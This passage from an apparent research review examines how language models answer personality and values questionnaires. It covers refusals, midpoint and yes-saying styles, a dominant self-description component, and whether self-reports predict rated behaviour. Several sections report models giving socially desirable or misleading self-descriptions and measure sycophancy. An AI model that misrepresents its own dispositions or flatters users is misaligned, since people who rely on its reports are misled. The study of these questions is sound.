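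Refusals are much rarer in 2026 panels that require a numeric answer. Contreras obtained a usable answer in 99.96% of about 258,000 attempts, and every model's refusal rate was below 0.1%. The wording of Contreras's new items, which describe behaviour ("I tend to") instead of feelings, can't be the main reason, because the total also includes a standard Big Five questionnaire.

The procedure probably explains much of the difference. The prompt asked for a single number in a fixed format, and the program retried failed answers until it got a valid one. For most models, it also counted any reply over 500 characters that lacked this format as a formatting failure. A long explanation of why an AI can't rate itself could therefore have triggered a retry instead of being recorded as a refusal. The low refusal rate shows that current models will produce a number when pressed, but it doesn't measure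 how often they would decline if given the option.

Plisiecki and colleagues also asked for a single integer, and 5,113 of 72,150 answers (7.1%) were missing under their neutral prompt. The share fell to 3.1% under a prompt that asked the models to imitate a typical person, and to 3.3% under one that asked them to base their answers on something in their own functioning that resembled the human experience. The last prompt also said that a thoughtful hedge was more useful than a refusal, so it may have replaced some missing answers with midpoint ones.

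Under the neutral prompt, 48 models gave no usable answer to any COPE item, which accounts for 2,880 missing answers, more than half the total. This looks more like a problem with how the questionnaire was presented than 48 separate refusals, especially since only two models completed it even when imitating a person. Without COPE, about 3.2% of answers are missing. These figures count every kind of unusable reply, so they are upper limits on refusal.

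### Midpoint and extreme answers

When a prompt rules out refusal, a cautious model can still choose the midpoint. Wachter and colleagues argue that a neutral middle option isn't the same as an option to decline, because research on people shows that the midpoint's meaning is ambiguous. A language model's answer of 3 on a five-point scale could be a moderate position, a lack of any position, or a refusal in the only form the prompt allows.

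Models use the middle of the scale more than people do. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė had 37 models answer in the role of real employees. On average, the models chose the ends of the scale 22 percentage points less often than the employees did, and the midpoint 17 points more often. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) reports a similar pattern. People gave extreme answers 27.0% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.4-mini and at most 19.6% for any of the specialised decision models in the study. Every model used the midpoint at least as often as people did.

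Caution is only one possible reason for a model to avoid the ends of the scale. When a model plays a particular person, it has to guess answers from limited information, and a guess near the middle is rarely far wrong. A model could therefore avoid the ends when imitating others without hedging in its answers about itself. Only the differences between models matter for a general factor, and the range from 2.4% to 19.6% suggests that these differences are large.

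*Probable but Not Valid* also found that every model separated forward-keyed from reverse-keyed statements less sharply than people did. Hedging would have this effect. In the refusal example, the gap between the two answers falls from 3.2 to 1.28 points. But hedging should move both kinds of answers towards the middle, and for several decision models nearly all of the shift towards agreement came from the reverse-keyed statements. The paper therefore attributes that shift to models misreading the reversed statements, which seems right for those models.

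Midpoint answers can also distort comparisons of values. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) studies how closely language models match the values of different groups of Europeans. It includes an artificial respondent that always answers at the midpoint. This respondent has no views, but its answers are closer to those of people who answer moderately than to those of people who choose extremes. If one group uses the ends of the scale less than another, a model that hedges will appear to share that group's values.

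Including the same artificial respondent in a factor analysis could help test whether hedging alone produces the first component. If it does, all the models would lie on a line between the artificial respondent and the model with the most pronounced profile. If the models instead differed in a real disposition or in desirable responding, some might fall beyond the artificial respondent, because they could then give unflattering answers.

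A second check is to measure each model's extremeness (its average distance from the midpoint) on neutral items. If hedging drives the component, a model's extremeness should predict its score on that component. Meyer and colleagues note that separating midpoint and extreme tendencies from the trait would add requirements to a questionnaire's design.

### From one questionnaire to another

Refusal can produce a factor across many questionnaires only if the same models refuse on all of them. Lee and colleagues published refusal rates that allow a rough test of this. Across their eight models, the rates on the Big Five Inventory and the Short Dark Triad correlate at .96, .94 and .98 under the three prompts. The two questionnaires cover different traits, so the tendency to refuse appears to be general.

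A model's refusal rate depends heavily on the prompt. Refusal rates on the Big Five Inventory under one prompt correlate with those under another at only .43 to .77. Changing the prompt alters how models rank by refusal rate more than changing the questionnaire does. A study that uses only one prompt could therefore find a strong refusal factor that would not replicate under another. These correlations come from only eight models, mostly small ones from 2024 or earlier, so they are imprecise and may not hold for current models.

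No study appears to have tested whether a model that favours the midpoint on one questionnaire also does so on others. Contreras found that self-reported guardedness formed a separate factor, nearly unrelated to the other four, but describing oneself as cautious is different from answering cautiously. Plisiecki and colleagues have released the answers of their 50 models, so researchers could test this directly by counting each model's midpoint answers on half of the questionnaires that have a midpoint and correlating the counts with those from the other half. Each half should cover many unrelated topics.

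## The dominant component across 45 questionnaires

In *The Pinocchio Dimension*, an earlier version of the study of 50 models and 45 questionnaires, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) argued that the dimension they found measures how far a model presents itself as having inner experiences. They named it after the puppet who wants to be a real boy. Their results support part of this interpretation, but yes-saying and desirable responding could also account for much of the dimension, and the scoring doesn't separate them from it.

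### Building the component

The models came from 16 providers and ranged from small ones such as Command R7B to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Each model rated the items one at a time under three prompts. The main results come from the neutral prompt, which told the model only that it was completing a psychometric questionnaire. The human-simulation prompt asked for a typical person's answer, and the analog prompt asked for the nearest equivalent in the model's own functioning.

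For each questionnaire, Plisiecki and colleagues kept one score per model, based on the first factor or component of the answers, so a 100-item personality inventory counted no more than a five-item scale about conspiracy beliefs. They then ran a principal component analysis on the table of 50 models and 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%.

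A component's share of the variance is its average squared correlation with the columns:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{45}\sum_{q=1}^{45} r_q^2$$

Here $r_q$ is the correlation between the component and the score for questionnaire $q$. A share of 47.1% corresponds to a typical correlation of about .69. Of the 45 scores, 32 had an absolute correlation above .50 with the component, and the absolute correlation for the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding was .910.

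Pure noise would also produce a first component, because the analysis picks whichever weighted sum happens to vary most. For $n$ models and $p$ unrelated scores, the expected share is approximately

$$\frac{1}{p}\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{p}{n-1}}\right)^2$$

which is 8.5% for 50 models and 45 scores. A correction for small tables lowers it to about 8%. The observed component is almost six times as large, so chance can't explain it. The second component is also too large to be noise, which would typically produce only about 4% once the first component had taken its share. But this benchmark rules out nothing except chance, and a shared response style would exceed it as easily as a shared disposition.

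In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same answers item by item. Across 1,308 items, the first component accounted for only 19.2% of the variance. The share is lower than for questionnaire scores because single answers are much noisier. When the models answered some items twice, the two sets of answers correlated at only .53 on average. The result is no less impressive, however, because noise would give only about 3% in a table of that shape.

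### Runs and personas in earlier studies

Most earlier factor studies couldn't have found a component like this, because the rows in their data didn't each represent a different model. Ye and colleagues note that researchers usually treat one model, or several models with varied prompts, as the population.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, took this approach with three GPT models. They ran each model 401 times, with a newly drawn randomness setting each time, and compared the results with those of 365 people. The questionnaires were the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits, and a 42-item scale of dark traits such as sadism.

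GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer to some items in every run, which made factor analysis impossible. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 varied more, but their answers to the dark-trait items had too little in common to justify looking for a factor. On the HEXACO-60, the expected six-factor model produced impossible correlations above 1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and no solution at all for GPT-4. Peereboom and colleagues called the six-factor model's fit to the human answers mediocre, so the questionnaire was partly responsible for these failures.

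They suggested that the traits may not exist in language models. Their data can't show that, because models may differ from one another on a trait that doesn't vary between runs of one model.

Petrov, Serapio-García and Rentfrow (2024), in *Limited ability of LLMs to simulate human psychological behaviours*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 personas instead. When the models played 150 characters, each described in a few sentences, the Big Five traits correlated much more strongly than they do in people, so a general factor can appear among the characters that one model plays. When the models were given 1,000 demographic profiles of real people, their answers leaned towards socially desirable traits, and Cronbach's alpha reached .70 on only three or four of 13 subscales, depending on the model.

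Zierahn and colleagues did use models as rows, but with a single Big Five inventory. They found that models' scores differed very little. This doesn't conflict with the 47.1%, because Plisiecki and colleagues standardised every column, so one dimension can dominate even when the differences between models are small.

### What the item ratings explain

The three psychology students who rated the items' social desirability also rated five other qualities, without knowing the hypothesis. Plisiecki and colleagues used all six ratings to predict each item's signed correlation with the component.

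| Rating | Correlation on its own | Coefficient in the joint model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | +.225 | +.233 | +.054 to +.413 |
| Observable behaviour | −.227 | −.093 | −.257 to +.072 |
| Beliefs about others or the world | −.052 | +.036 | −.126 to +.199 |
| Dependence on human life | −.031 | −.011 | −.127 to +.106 |
| Pleasantness | −.316 | +.033 | −.119 to +.184 |
| Social desirability | −.385 | −.406 | −.653 to −.159 |

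The coefficients are in standard deviations. If two items differ only in social desirability, by one standard deviation, the more desirable item's correlation with the component should be about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Models at the positive end of the component tend to agree more with statements about inner life and with socially undesirable statements. Unpleasant items also correlate more positively with the component, but this link disappears once the regression includes social desirability. Raters hardly agreed on how much an item depends on human life, so the near-zero coefficient for that rating means little.

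Together, the six ratings explain 22.1% of the differences between items in how they correlate with the component. This figure is not the share of the component, or of the differences between models, that comes from inner-life content and social desirability, and multiplying it by 47.1% would be meaningless.

Suppose models differed only in yes-saying, and it affected every item equally. Every item would then have the same correlation with the component, apart from noise. The ratings would explain about 0% of the differences between these correlations, even though a response style had produced the whole component. Conversely, desirable responding affects items very unequally, so the ratings could explain a lot of the differences even if the component were small.

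The highest value the 22.1% figure could reach is also well below 100%, because each correlation comes from noisy answers by at most 50 models. The figure is still better evidence about content than the earlier version of the study had, where a numerical representation of the items' wording explained only 3.7% of the differences in their loadings.

### Yes-saying and reversed answer scales

The items' correlations with the component range from +.829 to −.817. Many of the negative signs probably come from the way the questionnaires number their answers, so they may not rule out pure yes-saying. As Plisiecki and colleagues point out in the follow-up, 1 means strong agreement on the Psychological Well-Being Scales, so higher numbers mean disagreement. In their original form, the BIS/BAS scales, which measure sensitivity to punishment and reward, also run from 1 for "very true for me" to 4 for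 "very false for me".

Of the 15 items with the most negative correlations, nine come from the BIS/BAS scales and two from the Psychological Well-Being Scales. A reversed answer scale is a much simpler explanation than the face-value reading, in which models overwhelmed by their emotions (+.817) tended not to worry after doing poorly at something important (−.694).

These two questionnaires contain the statements about impulsivity and loneliness whose negative signs looked like evidence against yes-saying. They also contain most of the items that led Plisiecki and colleagues to describe the component's negative end as outward, reactive behaviour. That description is therefore probably wrong, although the reversed answer scales don't affect the models' scores on the component.

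Three of the other four negative items are better evidence against pure yes-saying. They describe calm or self-control, as in "In difficult situations, I can pause without immediately reacting" (−.629). A yes-sayer would agree with both these items and the ones about overwhelming emotions, but models at the positive end agreed with the calm and self-control items less than other models did.

Yes-saying could still be a large part of the component. The scoring doesn't use item keys and the regression has no term for keying, so neither removes yes-saying. If directional bias accounted for close to the 81 to 90% of systematic variance that Meyer and colleagues estimated in their panel, it would dominate the scores even on balanced questionnaires.

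The follow-up corrected the direction of the answer scales and rotated the first two components into two axes. The first axis, which mainly covers distress and loss of control, correlated with yes-saying at .89. However, agreement was the high-scoring answer on 226 of the items that clearly belonged to this axis and the low-scoring answer on only 14. Sincere reports of distress and a tendency to say yes would therefore produce similar scores on both measures.

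In the earlier version, Plisiecki and colleagues argued that yes-saying couldn't explain the component. For each item, they divided the variance of the models' answers under the neutral prompt by the variance under the human-simulation prompt. A high ratio means the models' answers varied much more when they described themselves than when they simulated people. The ratio was 12.92 for hearing a voice in the "mind's ear" while reading. Models at the positive end of the component gave higher answers mainly on high-ratio items, whereas general yes-saying should have raised their answers on all items.

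This argument assumes that yes-saying affects all items equally. Huang's results suggest that it is strongest where a model has little to report, and models may well have little to report about inner voices. The ratio also depends heavily on wording. Its correlation with the original values was .54 when the follow-up repeated the same items, .39 when it paraphrased them, and .11 when it used new items on the same themes.

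Eight items in the battery are about "gavagai", the meaningless word from the experiment on beliefs about intelligence, and they offer a cleaner measure of directional bias. No model can have a real opinion about whether gavagai changes, so a model's average agreement with equal numbers of statements for and against would reflect only that bias. Plisiecki and colleagues don't report how the gavagai scale correlates with the component, but this would be easy to calculate from the released answers.

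### Approved answers and missing answers

The component correlates .910 with the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, which strongly suggests that it measures desirable responding if the inventory was scored with its keys. Half of the inventory's 40 items are reverse-keyed, so a score that ignores the keys could measure yes-saying instead.

One of its items, "Once I've made up my mind other people can seldom change my opinion," has the highest positive correlation with the component (+.829). Agreement with this statement usually counts towards desirable responding, yet the models that agreed most tended to give disapproved answers to other items. Yes-saying explains this pattern better than desirable responding does, unless the models regard stubbornness as a fault.

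The students' ratings are better evidence for desirable responding, because they apply to single statements and don't depend on the inventory's scoring. The coefficient of −.406 is the largest of the six and has the sign one would expect if models differed in how willing they were to give disapproved answers. Its interval is wide, so the strength of the effect is uncertain.

Missing answers probably did not produce the component. Plisiecki and colleagues filled in only 3.2% of the questionnaire scores, and the first component still accounted for 41.3% of the variance under the analog prompt, where less than half as many answers were missing.

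The prompt changed which models scored high. A score based on the high-ratio items correlated with the neutral component at .864, but the models' rankings on that score under the neutral and analog prompts correlated at only .482. Finding a dominant component under both prompts therefore doesn't mean that each model has a fixed position on it.

### Denying an inner life

Closely related models can score very differently on the component. GPT-5.4 Pro scored nearly 12 units below GPT-5.4, or about 2.6 standard deviations. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed by a similar amount. Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that developers train some models to disclaim experiences, which would explain these gaps better than differences in architecture.

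The best evidence for this comes from the human-simulation prompt, which asked models to answer as a typical person. On the 226 items about distress and similar states, scored from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), the 12 models lowest on the first axis averaged .07 as themselves and .41 as a typical person. The 12 highest models averaged .54 as themselves and .55 as a typical person. The lowest models could evidently give the human answer but didn't give it when answering as themselves.

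A fixed habit of answering no would have lowered both sets of answers. But the result doesn't rule out socially desirable responding, because denying distress is also the approved answer. In the follow-up, Plisiecki and colleagues call this denial socially desirable responding "by proxy", because the people who prepared the training data, not the model, are managing the impression.

Even the models with the highest averages don't report much distress. An average of .54 is close to the midpoint, so the models differ mainly in whether they firmly deny distress or give middling answers. Hedging could produce that difference, but it should also pull favourable answers down towards the midpoint, so models with higher distress scores would report less happiness and meaning.

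Plisiecki and colleagues wrote a 48-item questionnaire, the Pinocchio Inventory, to measure the two kinds of self-description separately. One scale covers distress, flaws and ambitions such as gaining power, and the other covers happiness, warmth, inner speech and meaning. Among the 41 original models that were still available, the two scales correlated at +.27 across different versions of the questionnaire, whereas hedging alone would have made the correlation negative.

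The two scales also distinguish models that deny all kinds of experience from models that deny only the disapproved kind, a difference the original component obscures. GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro both scored .09 for distress, but GPT-5.4 Pro scored .48 on the favourable scale and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored .86. Gemini's profile fits desirable responding better than a general denial of inner life.

Models' scores on these scales are very stable if the prompt stays the same. Scores on the original items correlated at .93 between the two rounds of testing, which were eight months apart. Between the neutral and analog prompts, the correlation was only .60 for distress and .43 for the favourable scale.

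Plisiecki and colleagues then gave the questionnaire to 206 open-weight models, including 67 with versions from before and after post-training. Scores on the favourable scale were .20 higher on average after post-training, and rose in 62 of the 67 pairs. Distress scores hardly changed on average (+.04). However, larger post-trained models tended to have lower distress scores (r = −.42), a pattern absent before post-training (r = +.11). This link with size came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

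Yes-saying complicates these results too. Only four of the 24 items on each scale are reverse-keyed, which leaves two thirds of a model's directional bias in its score. After post-training, models agreed more with each group of distress items (by .09 to .20), but also with statements about staying calm (by .22). This contradiction suggests that yes-saying accounts for part of the rise on the favourable scale. The test format may also have contributed, because the earlier versions had to answer with a number, while most of the later ones could reply freely.

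The questionnaire measures yes-saying with two pairs of opposite statements, such as feeling anxious and feeling relaxed. Among the 183 models with enough valid answers, the distress and favourable scales correlated at .36. Controlling for the yes-saying index reduced this to .03, so yes-saying appears to explain most of the correlation. However, a four-item index is a rough measure, and among models without post-training, the correlation fell only from .52 to .26.

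## Whether the remaining factor reflects behaviour

Developers train assistants to be agreeable and careful, so questionnaire answers that present a model this way may be accurate. A general factor built from such answers would then measure a real disposition. The opposing view is that socially approved and cautious answers are measurement error, reflecting a habit in answering questionnaires that has no bearing on how a model handles requests. Corrections for response style can't settle this dispute alone because they use only the questionnaire answers, but evidence about behaviour outside the questionnaire can help.

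### What each view predicts

Suppose a model's questionnaire score is the sum of a disposition, a response style and noise, while a rating of its behaviour contains only the disposition and noise. If these parts are unrelated, the correlation between score and rating is

$$r_{xy} = \sqrt{w\,r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}$$

Here $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the reliabilities of the score and the rating, and $w$ is the share of the reliable differences in scores that comes from the disposition.

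The expected correlation ranges from 0, if response style produced the whole factor ($w = 0$), to about .70, if the disposition produced it ($w = 1$). The upper figure assumes that the score is almost perfectly reliable and the rating has a reliability of .5. Meyer and colleagues' estimates leave 10 to 19% for the disposition, which gives an expected correlation of only .22 to .30, so a real but small disposition would be hard to detect.

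The disposition view also predicts a general factor in behaviour. Models that handle risky requests carefully should tend to be agreeable in conversation too, if the same disposition causes both.

### How other people see the same person

Psychologists can test a person's self-description by asking someone who knows them. Bäckström and Björklund isolated an evaluative factor by comparing evaluative and neutral items, but it did not match the corresponding factor in peer ratings.

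Van der Linden and colleagues object to some studies that found no agreement between raters after controlling for agreement on the separate Big Five traits. Since a general factor is partly present in every trait, this control removes the agreement that the studies were looking for. Comparisons of the general factors without it find substantial overlap between self-ratings and other people's ratings.

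These findings are compatible. Someone who is organised and kind will probably also get high ratings from friends, but much of that agreement should also appear on neutral items, and taking the difference removes it. The remainder is the extra praise people give themselves, which their peers don't share. This remainder still predicted job performance, so it isn't pure error. The general factor in people therefore seems to mix a disposition that others can see with a more private tendency towards self-praise.

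### Twenty-five models and 151 raters

Contreras ran the closest equivalent for language models. The five factors from the 25-model study were Responsiveness (adapting and engaging), Deference (staying within the request and withholding judgement), Guardedness (refusing and being cautious), Boldness (being original and opinionated) and Verbosity (adding disclaimers, introductions and offers). Responsiveness was a broad "good assistant" factor, with items from 11 of the 12 themes in the original pool.

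To sample behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests, four for each factor. One asked for a thriller scene in which a character gets a fake driving licence, and another asked how many litter boxes two cats need. Each model answered every request five times, producing 2,500 replies. A group of 151 people gave 906 ratings of 300 of these replies, and three language models judged all of them, except that each skipped replies from its own developer's models. Every rater judged each reply on all five factors. The statement for Guardedness was "The AI held back from fully engaging with what was asked."

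The table shows the correlations across models. The last column is the highest correlation between self-reports and people's ratings that the reliabilities allow.

| Factor | Self-report and people (95% interval) | Self-report and model judges | People and model judges | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 (−.21 to .46) | .53 | .59 | .68 |
| Deference | −.10 (−.54 to .23) | .14 | .25 | .55 |
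| Guardedness | −.14 (−.49 to .16) | −.11 | .63 | .78 |
| Boldness | .10 (−.33 to .47) | −.11 | .55 | .70 |
| Verbosity | .40 (−.18 to .70) | .20 | .53 | .56 |
| Average | .09 (−.07 to .18) | .13 | .51 | |

People and judges agreed fairly well, so the models differed in ways that readers could see. The models' self-reports barely reflected those differences. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

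The Guardedness result is the strongest evidence against the disposition view. Models that described themselves as cautious weren't rated as more cautious, even though developers train models to be cautious and people's ratings were most reliable on this factor.

Self-reported Verbosity correlated best with human ratings, but much of that correlation comes from GPT-5.4 Nano, which described itself as exceptionally brief and also got the lowest human rating for Verbosity. Self-reported Verbosity hardly predicted the number of words in a model's replies (r = .12). It was slightly better at predicting how often a model offered further help (r = .35).

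Self-reported Responsiveness correlated more strongly with the model judges' ratings than with people's. The difference was statistically significant (p = .042), but only in a single test that wasn't corrected for testing five factors. Reply length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't explain the correlation with the judges' ratings. Contreras suggests that training may give judges and respondents a shared idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like.

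Differences in capability could also explain the agreement between the questionnaire and the model judges. The three Claude models scored highest on self-reported Responsiveness, while Gemma 3 27B and Phi 4, two fairly small open models, scored lowest. More capable models might both answer the questionnaire differently and write replies that judges prefer. Under either explanation, agreement with model judges isn't enough to show that a factor reflects behaviour as people see it.

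### Yes-saying in the five scales

Although the original pool had mixed keying, the 100 selected items don't form balanced scales. Under the published scoring directions, agreement always raises the score for Guardedness, Boldness and Verbosity, and always lowers it for Responsiveness and Deference.

A model gets a higher Responsiveness score for rejecting the statement that it treats instructions as a starting point, and also for rejecting the statement that it follows them exactly as stated. It gets a higher Boldness score for agreeing that it avoids qualifying language, and also for agreeing that it adds reminders that individual situations differ. A tendency to reject statements regardless of their content would produce the first combination, and a tendency to agree with them would produce the second.

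Contreras acknowledges that yes-saying may have inflated the scales' consistency, and recommends treating Boldness and Verbosity as forward-only. The same caution applies to all five scales. Small gaps between items originally labelled forward-keyed and reverse-keyed do little to rule out yes-saying when every item in a scale is scored in the same direction.

If models differed in yes-saying, Responsiveness and Deference should correlate positively with each other, as should the other three scales among themselves, while every correlation between the two groups should be negative. Calculated from the published self-report profiles, all ten correlations have the expected sign. Once all five scales are scored so that high means agreement, they correlate at .32 on average, and one component accounts for about 47% of their variance. Five unrelated scales would give about 35% in a panel of this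 size. (The similarity to Plisiecki and colleagues' 47.1% is a coincidence.)

Guardedness also looks less independent in these profiles. The Guardedness factor correlated at no more than .09 with any other factor, but models' Guardedness scores correlated at −.64 with their Deference scores.

Real traits could be related in this pattern too, so the signs don't prove that yes-saying is responsible. Contreras concludes that models' self-reports and open-ended behaviour are largely unconnected, but the signs suggest that yes-saying could be obscuring some useful self-description. Researchers could check by centring each model's answers on a balanced set of items from the full pool, recalculating the five scores and comparing them with the human ratings again.

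### High alphas, replicated factors and a small panel

The five scales have alphas of .930 to .974, and their factors replicated almost perfectly between two halves of the data. Neither result is direct evidence about $w$. A stable habit of disagreeing would be enough to produce the high alphas.

The two halves also came from different runs of the same 25 models. A model that answers no in its first 15 runs will probably answer no in the next 15, so response styles replicate just as traits do. Correcting for unreliability doesn't help either, because a stable response style counts as reliable.

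In a harder test that left out one developer at a time, at least 90% of the items stayed on their original factor each time. This is good evidence that no single developer's models produced the whole structure. But without OpenAI's four models, the Verbosity factor changed substantially, with a congruence of only .611.

A panel of 25 models can more easily rule out a close match between self-reports and ratings than a weak one. Contreras estimates that detecting a true correlation of .40 with 80% power would take about 50 models. Combining the intervals in the table with the equation above shows which values of $w$ remain possible.

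For Responsiveness, the interval's upper end is .46 and the ceiling is .68, so the disposition could account for between none and almost half of the reliable differences in scores. For Guardedness, the upper end is only .16, so the disposition could account for at most about 4%. These limits are rough and probably too narrow, because models from the same developer aren't independent. The data are therefore strong evidence against treating self-reported caution as a measure of the caution people noticed in these replies, but they don't settle whether the "good assistant" factor reflects behaviour.

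### Answers to real user queries

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared eight open models' questionnaire profiles with the replies those models were most likely to give. It used 104 real queries from chat logs and advice forums, each with five ready-made replies. In an earlier study, 681 people had rated how closely each reply matched their own thinking, which linked particular replies to values and Big Five traits. A model's score for kindness, for example, depended on the probability it assigned to the replies that kind people identified with.

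Two questionnaires ranked a model's ten values similarly, with an average correlation of .74, but the questionnaire rankings correlated at only about .30 with the rankings from the model's replies. For the five personality traits, the rankings from two questionnaires correlated at .77 with each other, but at .26 and .11 with the rankings from replies. The trait correlations are noisy because each ranking has only five entries, and they ranged from −.80 to +.90 across models.

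Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaires consistently because they recognise what the items measure. To test this, they rewrote items to hide the trait. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps conversations going after others have run out of things to say. On the Big Five questionnaire, the intended trait explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers before the rewrite and 24% after. On the values questionnaire, the share fell from 53% to 43%, though this change is less certain.

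Instruction tuning had a similarly uneven effect. In four pairs of models from before and after tuning, questionnaire scores for socially approved values rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, while scores based on replies rose in seven and fell in five. This supports the style view, since tuning made the models' self-descriptions more flattering without consistently changing their likely replies to match.

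The replies, however, are an imperfect measure of behaviour. The probability of a ready-made reply depends on its wording as well as the values it expresses. Even when people's ratings replaced the models' probabilities, the intended values explained only 8.4% of the differences between replies, compared with 2.3% expected by chance. People's questionnaire answers predicted which replies they identified with, so the replies contain some relevant information, but probably not much.

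The study also compares how each model ranks its own values in the two formats. These results are only indirect evidence about a general factor, which is about how models rank against each other. A model could rank its values differently in the two formats and still be more agreeable than most other models in both.

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) compared 25 models with one another. They turned questionnaire statements about empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into everyday dilemmas and asked each model for advice. For the comparison with self-reports, they used only dilemmas on which people disagreed, because a model disposed towards empathy might still sensibly advise against an empathetic response in a clear-cut case.

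All 25 models described themselves as fairly unimpulsive, but most recommended the impulsive option more than half the time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the midpoint of a rating scale may not represent the same level of impulsiveness as an even split of recommendations. More relevantly, self-reports often failed to predict which models gave more impulsive, empathetic or assertive advice.

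One reason may be that the models gave very similar advice, which left less variation for a questionnaire to predict. Even on the dilemmas that divided people most evenly, ten models from different families agreed more than 83% of the time on average.

### Self-reports about one particular behaviour

Even in people, broad traits predict single acts poorly, and correlations rarely exceed about .20. A fairer test might therefore ask a model about the specific behaviour being measured. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 11 models on four tasks covering risk-taking, sycophancy, honesty and implicit bias. For instance, models were asked how they intended to play a particular card game rather than whether they were cautious in general.

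When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, these specific self-reports correlated with behaviour at .40 on average, excluding implicit bias. Big Five scores barely predicted behaviour on the same three tasks, with no average correlation above .07.

Not all of the .40 is evidence of a disposition, because a model's description of how it will act is still in the conversation when it does the task. When Kocielnik and colleagues put the questions and the task in separate conversations, the correlation for honesty fell only from .67 to .53, but the correlation for sycophancy fell from .47 to −.07. The sycophancy questions had apparently influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. The honesty task measured how well a model's confidence held up, which is narrower than everyday honesty.

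On the implicit-bias task, models produced more stereotyped answers in the settings where they reported stronger intentions to avoid bias. The correlation was −.66 even across separate conversations. A self-report can therefore be systematically related to behaviour and still mislead a reader who takes it at face value.

These correlations compare one model under different settings, such as random seeds and system prompts, so they don't show whether differences between models on a general factor predict behaviour. They do make it unlikely that all self-reports by language models are unrelated to behaviour. Two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation when self-reports and behaviour were measured in separate conversations.

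### Behaviour that the studies didn't sample

Defenders of a general factor can argue that the studies measured the wrong behaviour. Contreras averaged each Guardedness rating over all 20 requests, including questions about cats and the Roman Empire that call for little caution. On the four requests written to elicit caution, the correlation between self-reported and rated Guardedness rose from −.14 to +.35.

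That reversal gives the disposition view some support, but the evidence is weak. The interval runs from −.05 to .62, and each model had only about seven relevant ratings. The same restriction changed Responsiveness from .18 to −.42, and those Responsiveness ratings had a reliability close to zero. A convincing test would need many more requests that call for caution, and enough ratings to measure each model reliably.

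Another defence is that a factor can be real as self-description even if it predicts nothing else. Users do ask models what they are like, so stable differences in the answers matter. But the answers depend on the question format. Alongside the rating items, Contreras gave the models 60 short scenarios and asked which of four responses they would be most likely to give. Scenario scores and ratings on the same themes correlated at −.07 on average. Both formats were self-reports, yet they ranked the models in unrelated ways. The factor may therefore describe how models fill in rating scales rather than how they describe themselves in general.

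Researchers could test the component that Plisiecki and colleagues found by having users talk freely with a large panel of models about inner life, asking whether they get anxious or what they do when they are alone. People would then rate how readily each model claims such experiences. If the questionnaire predicted those ratings, the component would reflect a real difference in how models talk about themselves. Researchers would still need a separate test of whether it also predicts how carefully models handle a risky request.
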